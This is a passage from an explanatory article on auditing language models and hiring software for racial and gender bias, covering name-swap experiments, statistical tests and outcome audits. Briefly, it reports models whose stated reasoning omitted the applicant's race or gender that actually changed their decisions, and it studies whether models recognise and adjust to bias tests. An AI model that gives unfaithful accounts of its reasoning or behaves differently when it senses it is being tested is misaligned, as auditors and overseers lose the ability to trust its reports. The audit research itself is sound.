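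GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. These pairs contribute nothing to the gap. The other 1,396 pairs are discordant:

- in b = 953, the model advanced only the applicant with the White name;
- in c = 443, it advanced only the applicant with the Black name.

The gap is the difference between these counts as a share of all pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

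McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If names made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. In 1,396 tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √1,396 ≈ 37. The observed difference of 510 is almost 14 times as large. The version of the test that Gao and colleagues used gives

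χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The "− 1" is a continuity correction, which adjusts for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. It hardly matters here, but it can change the conclusion of a small audit. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with eight discordant pairs, split seven to one. The p-value is 0.034 without the correction and 0.077 with it. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the corrected test had an average false-positive rate of 1.9% instead of the intended 5%, so it missed more real effects than necessary. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which gives a p-value of 0.039 in the example and had a false-positive rate that never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

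McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advertisement here appears in four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time drawing whole advertisements at random with replacement. The 95% interval for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is 1.82 to 2.43 points.

Google's Gemma-4-31B favoured Black names by 0.67 points, and only 547 pairs of résumés received different decisions. Because the résumés were paired, the standard error of that gap is about 0.10 points. With unmatched résumés in each group, it would have been about 0.46 points, and the gap would have been indistinguishable from zero. An unpaired audit would have needed roughly 22 times as many résumés for the same precision.

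### What the fourteen models did

In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. The gender results come from 48,048 pairs per model.

| Model | Race gap in points (95% interval) | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
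| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
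| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 | 881 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names at the 5% level, and the gap remained significant for all but Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast after a Bonferroni correction for testing 14 models. The other four later models showed no significant gap, and their confidence intervals rule out an advantage for White names of more than 0.27 points under this prompt.

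Gao and colleagues describe the GPT-3.5-turbo gap as larger than the one among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. The published article by Kline and colleagues gives 2.1 points for employers, almost exactly the same as the model's gap. The two are still hard to compare, because employers contacted about 24% of applicants while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. The model rejected roughly 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names.

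The claim that bias reversed between generations of models is weaker than the individual results because it rests on a single model from before 2024. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in the training that follows a model's initial training on text, which is plausible, but they cannot test this with their queries. A model's result on race also does not predict its result on gender. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant race gap but had the largest gender gap, 5.8 points in favour of women.

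Many decisions can change even when the average gap is small. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), but these split almost evenly between the two names. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2% of pairs, but nearly two-thirds of those favoured the Black name. The changes in GPT-oss-120b's decisions might come from individual names that help one applicant and hurt another, or from randomness that remains at a temperature of zero. Random changes favour each name equally often, so they increase the number of pairs with different answers without creating an average gap.

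### Removing the name

An auditor can also remove the name and see whether the gap disappears. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, did this with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. They chose first names whose final sound and written character strongly indicate gender. Five language models scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

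Hoffstedde and colleagues then ran the résumés through a filter that replaced each name with a placeholder. GPT-4o refused 42% of these requests, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. For the other models, removing the name reduced the advantage for women, which had been 0.139 points, by 0.135 points. An instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender had reduced it by only 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant.

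Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the models infer an applicant's gender mainly from the name. The test's design made this result almost inevitable, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions of each résumé. Removing it made the versions identical, so any remaining gap had to be noise. The test did confirm that the filter worked and that nothing else differed by mistake. It also measured the noise. At a temperature of zero, 17% of the identical pairs still received different scores.

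An auditor learns more from removing names when the résumés come from real people, because men's and women's résumés may also differ in wording, hobbies or work history. If removing the names shrinks a gap, the names caused that part of it. The rest could come from real differences in qualifications or from other clues to identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity after identifying details were removed. An employer that hides names may therefore reduce the bias without eliminating it.

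Removing the name also lets the auditor compare each named version with the nameless one, which can show whether a gap comes from a bonus for one name or a penalty for the other. But a model may react to the placeholder itself, as GPT-4o's refusals show.

### What a paired result supports

The GPT-3.5-turbo result supports the causal claim that, with this prompt and these advertisements, replacing a distinctively Black name with a distinctively White one increased by 2.12 percentage points the share of applicants that this version of the model advanced. The two applicants in each pair differed only in name, and choosing the names at random spread the comparison over many names.

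The claim does not extend to other signals, because a model that ignores names may still respond to a dialect, a club membership or the adjectives in Keita and colleagues' experiment. It also may not hold for later versions of the model or for other prompts, since changes in the question's format or the surrounding context can alter the result.

A name-swap test also does not show how the screener affects real applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that their results do not represent the average African American, who may not have a distinctive name. Real applicants also differ in qualifications, so a screener that ignores names can still reject one group more often if fewer of its members meet a requirement. Auditors can detect this difference only from records of real decisions.

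Finally, the screener is only one step in hiring. Gao and colleagues tested general-purpose models with their own prompt, but a vendor's product may add filters, scores and cut-offs, and a recruiter may overrule it. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Kline and colleagues warn that a correspondence audit can miss bias that appears only at later stages, or among applicants with qualifications the audit did not include, so an employer would probably need more evidence than a clean result to rebut a charge of discrimination. They are unsure whether a gap found in an audit could win a discrimination case by itself, but think it could help regulators decide which companies to investigate.

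## Why counterfactual tests of the same models disagree

Some counterfactual tests have found language models biased in favour of women and ethnic minorities, some have found them biased against these groups, and others have found no detectable bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, of which two found bias in favour of disadvantaged groups, four found bias against them, and two found both. Tests of the same model can also give opposite results. GPT-4o-mini advanced more women than men in Gao, Jiang and Yan's yes-or-no test, but in Keita and colleagues' experiment its salary estimates averaged $899 more for the male version of a résumé than for the female one.

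That conflict is fairly easy to explain. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions also differed in their adjectives, and only the adjectives had a detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini. Other conflicts are harder to explain. In one of the eight audits on Lukk's list, Nghiem and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among several candidates, but assigned women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time.

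### Rating one request or ranking several

Lukk suspected that the format of the question was responsible. He created 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, each with a name that signals race and gender. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several.

The direction of the bias depended on the task. When rating, the models gave appeals under Black names 0.09 points more than appeals under White names (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14), with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian names. When ranking, they placed Asian names 0.067 positions below White names (0.017 to 0.116) and treated Black and White names alike. These effects are small. By comparison, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had caused it themselves. The models rated appeals alone but ranked them in groups,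 so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of seeing rival claimants.

Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. A transparent prompt repeated the same appeal under different names, and the typical model split the money equally every time. In a disguised prompt, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the names across stories so that differences between the stories would cancel out. When the disguised prompts varied race, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of them, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

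Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias. The dollar figures are weak evidence for this, because they average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction. Random differences therefore cannot cancel out, and the average will be above zero even for unbiased models. Disguised prompts also allow far more random differences than prompts in which everyone gets the same amount. Lukk would have needed a placebo arm, with names from only one group, to find out how much of the $121 was bias.

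### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included one when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked their five models to rate an application, accept or reject it, or rank four applications. In the disguised rankings, the four candidates had applications of different quality. Vohra and Ravikiran arranged them in a Graeco-Latin square, which works like this (1 is the strongest application):

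| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black, 1 | White, 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 2 |
| B | White, 2 | Black, 4 | Asian, 3 | Hispanic, 1 |
| C | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 1 | Black, 2 | White, 4 |
| D | Asian, 4 | Hispanic, 2 | White, 1 | Black, 3 |

None of the four prompts looks like an audit on its own, but across all four, each group appears once at every quality level and once in every position, so neither quality nor position can explain a difference in average rank.

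The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. But the main test was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's. It compared the effect of a Black name on hiring ratings with its effect on hiring rankings, and the difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

The ratings may show a small real effect. They were 0.047 points higher for Black names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half of what Lukk found. Both results would have been significant if Vohra and Ravikiran had tested nothing else. In triage the difference was close to zero.

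For the rankings, the planted controls are little help in judging a penalty as small as Lukk's 0.067 positions, because the smallest planted disparity that the test could distinguish from zero was 0.25 positions, almost four times as large.

The equivalence test is stronger evidence, and the standard errors explain why it was conclusive only in hiring. To pass, the whole 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, must lie within 0.067 positions of zero:

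| Ranking data | Standard error | Interval extends by | Could an estimate of exactly zero pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, first 150 prompts | 0.090 | 0.148 | No |
| Hiring, all 750 prompts | 0.027 | 0.044 | Yes |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.077 | No |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.137 | No |

Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they added the other 600 hiring prompts after seeing the first result. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions in favour of Black names, and it passed. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings. The combined hiring estimate compares Black names with White names, whereas Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions fell on Asian names. The data therefore rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants, but not for Asian applicants.

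Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's appeals on their five models. Both effects were in the directions Lukk had reported, but neither differed significantly from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the charity appeals. It may also depend on the instructions, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and suggest that forcing models to rank equal candidates could have caused part of the published reversal.

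List order had a clearer effect than any name. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two is not statistically significant. The article's title, "The Audit Decides the Verdict", overstates these results. Neither rewording the instructions nor having the models answer through function calls, as software agents do, made a detectable difference.

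A scheduling flaw in the rewording experiment nearly produced a false finding by giving Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones given White names. With one new wording, applications under Black names scored 0.32 points lower than those under White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications across wordings, the new wording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points.

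### Whether the models recognise the test

A model may behave better than usual if it recognizes a prompt as a bias test. To measure this recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had already answered, and asked what the request was for. They asked this both as an open-ended question and as a multiple-choice question with five options, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias".

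| Candidates in the ranking prompt | Share of rankings tied | Called a bias test, from a list of options | Called a bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, names from one group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

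The 70% in the third row is weak evidence that the disguise failed, because offering "a test of fairness" as an option evidently prompted the answer. The models gave the same answer for 74% of the prompts in the last row, which contained no racial comparison. When they had to describe the purpose in their own words, they almost never mentioned bias in either case.

The hobby prompts also help interpret Lukk's equal splits. Lukk suggests that the models may have detected an audit, because they rarely split the money equally between appeals that differed only in the cause of the hardship. But the cause of someone's hardship, unlike a hobby, is a plausible reason to give them more or less money. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied the candidates every time when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the models may simply treat people equally when nothing relevant separates them, a reading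 Lukk also considers.

The experiment cannot settle the matter because the models also called most of the hobby prompts bias tests. In either case, a transparent ranking that always ends in a tie cannot show how a model would treat candidates who differ, as real applicants do. The probe is also limited because a model's later description of a request may not reflect what influenced its original decision. The same limit applies to tests of AI agents.

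### Adding realistic context

A short audit prompt may also omit context that affects the result. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) asked models whether to interview applicants with real information-technology résumés. They changed the names and included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With little other context, the four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview decisions of about two percentage points at most.

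Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps of 6 to 9 points emerged for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

The gaps stayed at a similar size after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which could otherwise have explained the result. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this last condition, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

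The models' written reasoning did not mention the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

Realistic detail does not always produce gaps this large. Gao, Jiang and Yan used real job advertisements, and their largest racial gap was about three points. Karvonen and Marks generally gave no detailed job description, but the two experiments also used different résumés and mostly different models, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, finding no gap with a short prompt is weak evidence that there will be none with an employer's much longer prompt.

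### Names and explicit labels

Most audits of medical models state the patient's race outright. This could make a model unusually careful and hide a bias that a name would reveal. Young and Matthews tested this idea in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026) by describing patients either with a label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", or with a name. Their larger experiment covered 17 models in 24 configurations, and most of these also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician.

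Testing with names revealed no hidden penalty. In 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient, no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction applied within a single model. All six used explicit labels and favoured Black patients.

A label and a name can have almost the same effect on a model even when only one of the effects is statistically significant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the six, rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher on a ten-point scale when the prompt stated their race, and 0.140 points higher when it gave only a name. Only the first difference passed the significance threshold, so a significant result for labels alone does not show that names have no effect.

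The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioid offers. On the clinician's cases, the data rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings, but only differences of more than about 16 percentage points in how often an opioid was offered. Nine of the 17 configurations that assessed these cases also offered an opioid to at least 95% of the White male patients, so they could hardly have offered one more often to any other group.

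In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Their ratings were nearly identical for every group only because the models were not assessing pain. Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating before running the main tests.

Young and Matthews also found that a result can depend heavily on one name. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men, but most of this gap came from one White male name, Greg Baker. His average rating was 7.67, the lowest of the 16 names. The other groups averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White male name. They did not test this difference formally, but an audit that used Greg Baker as its only White male name could have reported a bias against White men.

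The choice of model affected recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B, run at different numerical precision on different software, differed by about 25 percentage points.

### Whether swapping a name isolates race

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether a gap would show racial discrimination even if the auditor had solved all of these technical problems.

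*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many researchers consider audit studies the gold standard for detecting discrimination. An American court took a similar view in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which Phenomenal World (2019) discusses. The court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

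Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a causal effect alone cannot justify the label. Justifying it also requires an account of what the racial category means in the society in question, and a moral theory of how people should treat one another given that meaning.

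Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question whether everything else can stay the same when race changes. In their example, a prosecutor has files on a Black arrestee and a White arrestee, neither of whom has been arrested before. A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find the Black arrestee's clean record more surprising, and so more impressive, than the White arrestee's identical record. For a similar reason, a recruiter could read the same degree differently under two names.

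Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore see choosing what to hold constant as partly a moral decision. If the prosecutor charged White arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same record, this would be discrimination only if the same record ought to count equally for both. In recent hiring tests, most of the significant racial gaps favour Black names, but on this view the gaps alone cannot establish that the models discriminate against White applicants. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that counterfactual methods may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

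Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an audit can change a signal of race without changing anyone's race. The auditor keeps the category fixed and switches the signal from the value it would normally have for one group to the value it would have for another. If the decision changes, the decision-maker responds to the category through that signal. Similarly, nobody can turn a forged painting into an original, but a dealer could test whether authenticity affects the price by changing the label.

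Weinberger applies this to Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which commoners step off the pavement to make way for Royals, who wear purple capes. Kohler-Hausmann points out that studying the effect of capes would not explain what a Royal is or why anyone defers to one. Weinberger agrees, but says that putting a cape on a commoner would still be a good test of whether people treat the two groups differently.

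The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves social and moral questions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject empirical tests, but they want researchers to state and defend their assumptions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the result. A name swap can show that a system treats two signals differently, but deciding whether the difference is wrongful takes a further argument, which an audit report should make openly.

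Weinberger's account also depends on the signal tracking the category, which needs checking with language models. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind complete applications, including affiliations, the models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 48% of the time for Native American applicants and 8% for White ones. In most of the remaining cases, they answered that they could not tell. Different signals for the same group can also give different results. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which the effects of different signals on models' answers only partly overlapped.

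### Designing a more reliable test

Young and Matthews caution that they have not tested whether each of their own precautions changes an audit's conclusions. Even so, the errors and conflicts in these studies support several design choices:

- Test the system with the employer's full prompt, output format and settings, and then vary the format. Results from one configuration may not apply to another, even when the underlying model is the same.
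- Check that the system associates each name with the intended group, and see whether removing any one name changes the result.
- Include disguised comparisons, with a placebo arm, if the system ranks candidates.
- Rotate names across applications and list positions. In every subset of the data, check that each group received applications of the same average quality.
- Choose cases on which the system could plausibly decide either way, and remove any answer that it could copy from the prompt.
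- Ask the system to describe the purpose of a prompt in its own words before offering any options, and ask the same question about prompts that contain no demographic comparison.
- Collect enough data for an equivalence test to be conclusive. For an 80% chance of passing when there is no real gap, the standard error must be about a third of the margin.

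## What records of real decisions show that paired tests miss

A name swap cannot show how a system affects real applicants, who differ in more than their names. An outcome audit uses records of real decisions to compare how often a system selects people from different groups.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

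r = s_group / s_top.

Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

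A screener that shortlists 30% of one group and 26% of another passes the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.87. The callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 9.65% and 6.45%, have a ratio of 0.67 and fail, although the gap between them is smaller (3.2 percentage points, compared with 4).

Small groups can fall below 0.8 by chance, so analysts usually add a significance test:

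z = (s_top − s_group) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_top + 1/n_group)),

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined and each n is a number of applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

### Three studies of one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from other players in its database. The model then recommends some applicants, and employers typically reject the rest.

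The first outside audit took place in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, who reported it in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), had the source code, the completed working files for seven models, and the full data for one of them. They asked whether pymetrics checked its models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them, and found that it did. They also corrupted the training data on purpose but could not get a biased model past the check, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of the article's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the auditors say that the company did not alter their methods or results.

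The check that Wilson and colleagues examined used a reference group rather than the people who would apply for each job. The group typically contained more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic category. The auditors warned that real applicants might differ from this group. The company said it retested its models on real applicants every year, but the audit did not cover those retests.

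In 2023, researchers at pymetrics published selection rates for all applications combined, and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues then obtained the records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The combined figures again looked acceptable. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, so the ratio was

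0.525 / 0.583 ≈ 0.90.

But the result changed when they tested each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions combined | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions combined | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions assessed | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
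| Positions with adverse impact | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| The same, after correction for multiple tests | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

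A small invented example shows how combining positions can hide adverse impact:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.91 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (z ≈ 3.9). Job 2 slightly favours Black applicants, which raises the combined ratio to 0.91. But a Black applicant rejected for job 1 gains nothing from the higher rate at job 2. Bommasani and colleagues argue that relying on the combined figure is at best an incomplete reading of the federal guidelines, which were written to identify discrimination by a single employer and apply to each job separately.

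Comparing each group with the best-performing group in each position exaggerates the gaps somewhat, because that group may have done best partly by chance. But chance should affect Hispanic and Black applicants about equally, since the data contain similar numbers of each, and only six positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants after correction.

Missing data are a bigger problem, because about 60% of applicants gave no race. In 2020, pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers could decide whether pymetrics asked about race, which may explain some of the difference. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make them undercount adverse impact, since they had to leave out positions with too few applicants whose race was known. The selection rates could also be wrong in either direction if people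 who disclose their race play differently from people who don't.

### Why a name swap would have found nothing

The models scored gameplay and never received applicants' names. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the training data also did not include race, sex or obvious proxies such as postcodes. A name-swap test that submitted the same gameplay under the names Greg Baker and Jamal Jones would therefore have found no difference in scores, even for the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants.

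The disparity has to come from the gameplay. Wilson and colleagues had full data for only one model, and for that model they compared 64 features of play between each pair of five racial and ethnic groups. The distributions differed significantly in 112 of the 640 comparisons after correction for multiple tests. A model that rewards some of these features can select one group more often without any information about race.

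American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and name swaps are designed to detect it. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking procedure produces substantially different outcomes for different groups, so detecting it requires data on outcomes. A 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under review, and Bommasani and colleagues consider the order's effect on employment law still unclear.

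Outcome records cannot show why a gap exists. Suppose the résumé screener shortlists only applicants with a forklift licence, and all of them, and that 60% of one group and 45% of another have one. The impact ratio is 0.75, even though the screener applies the same rule to both groups. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on whether the job needs the licence.

Outcome records can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose instead that 60% of group A and 66% of group B have the licence, but the screener rejects one in eleven of the licensed applicants in group B because of their names. It then shortlists 60% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but swapping the names on applications would expose the unequal treatment.

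Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance. Their results are enough to justify an investigation, but they cannot show that an employer broke the law or that a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well.

### Replaying applicants through every model

Bommasani and colleagues also used the stored gameplay for a different kind of counterfactual. They changed the job rather than a fact about the applicant, to find out whether some people would be rejected wherever they applied.

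The records suggested that this was a real possibility. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from the models. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The models rejected about 42% of applicants for the average position, so if the decisions had been independent, 0.42⁴ ≈ 3% of people would have been rejected from all four positions and about 0.02% from all ten. The published comparison uses each position's own rejection rate and also finds a large excess. But these applicants might have chosen jobs that did not suit them.

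Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored gameplay through 495 models. Because the company's infrastructure had changed over the years, only 939 applicants had results. Each model always gives the same gameplay the same score, so these results show what it would have recommended if the person had applied. Researchers could not run a comparable experiment with human recruiters.

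At least 52 of the 495 models, or about 11%, recommended each of the 939 applicants, but a real applicant wouldn't apply for 495 jobs. In a more realistic version, each applicant could apply only to models that shared at least one applicant with the models they had really faced. This gave applicants an average of 145 models to choose from, compared with the 1.23 they faced in reality. They had to apply to 25 of these to bring the chance of rejection by all 25 below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

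Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on a single vendor. They support this with data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, in which rejections by different employers were close to independent. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented résumés to be about equally appealing, so their data contain no applicants whom every employer would consider weak. Real applicants differ in quality, and separate recruiters who agreed about quality would also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicant quality affects this finding. Running the same applicants through several vendors' models would be a better test.

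The replay also depended on the vendor's cooperation. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto publication.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 makes outcome audits compulsory for some hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the minimum that the auditor must calculate:

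- For a tool that selects people, the selection rate and impact ratio of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.
- For a tool that gives scores, the same ratios, but based on the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.
- The number of people left out because their sex or race is unknown.

The employer must publish a summary of the results. The law does not define any ratio as a failure, and the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to a bad result.

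An audit of this kind suits the pymetrics models better than a name swap does, because it needs only outcomes and applicants' race and sex, but it could easily have missed the adverse impact. The rule lets an auditor combine data from several employers, and the guidance says they need not have been hiring for the same type of position. With all positions combined, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, and the lowest ratio that Bommasani and colleagues report for any combination of race and sex is about 0.89. The adverse impact at individual positions would appear only if the auditor separated them or the data came from a single job. The audit also does not link one person's applications, so it could not detect repeated rejection of the same people.

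Using the median as the cutoff can also hide a disparity. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups can score above the median equally often and still have very different chances of an interview.

Missing data can make even the required ratios uninformative. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people have an unknown race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much these people could change the ratio. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the Black selection rate would be 170/640 and the ratio 0.51. If it had selected every one, the rate would be 420/640 and the ratio 1.27. These extremes are unlikely, but the city forbids auditors from inferring race from other data to narrow the range.

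### What employers have published

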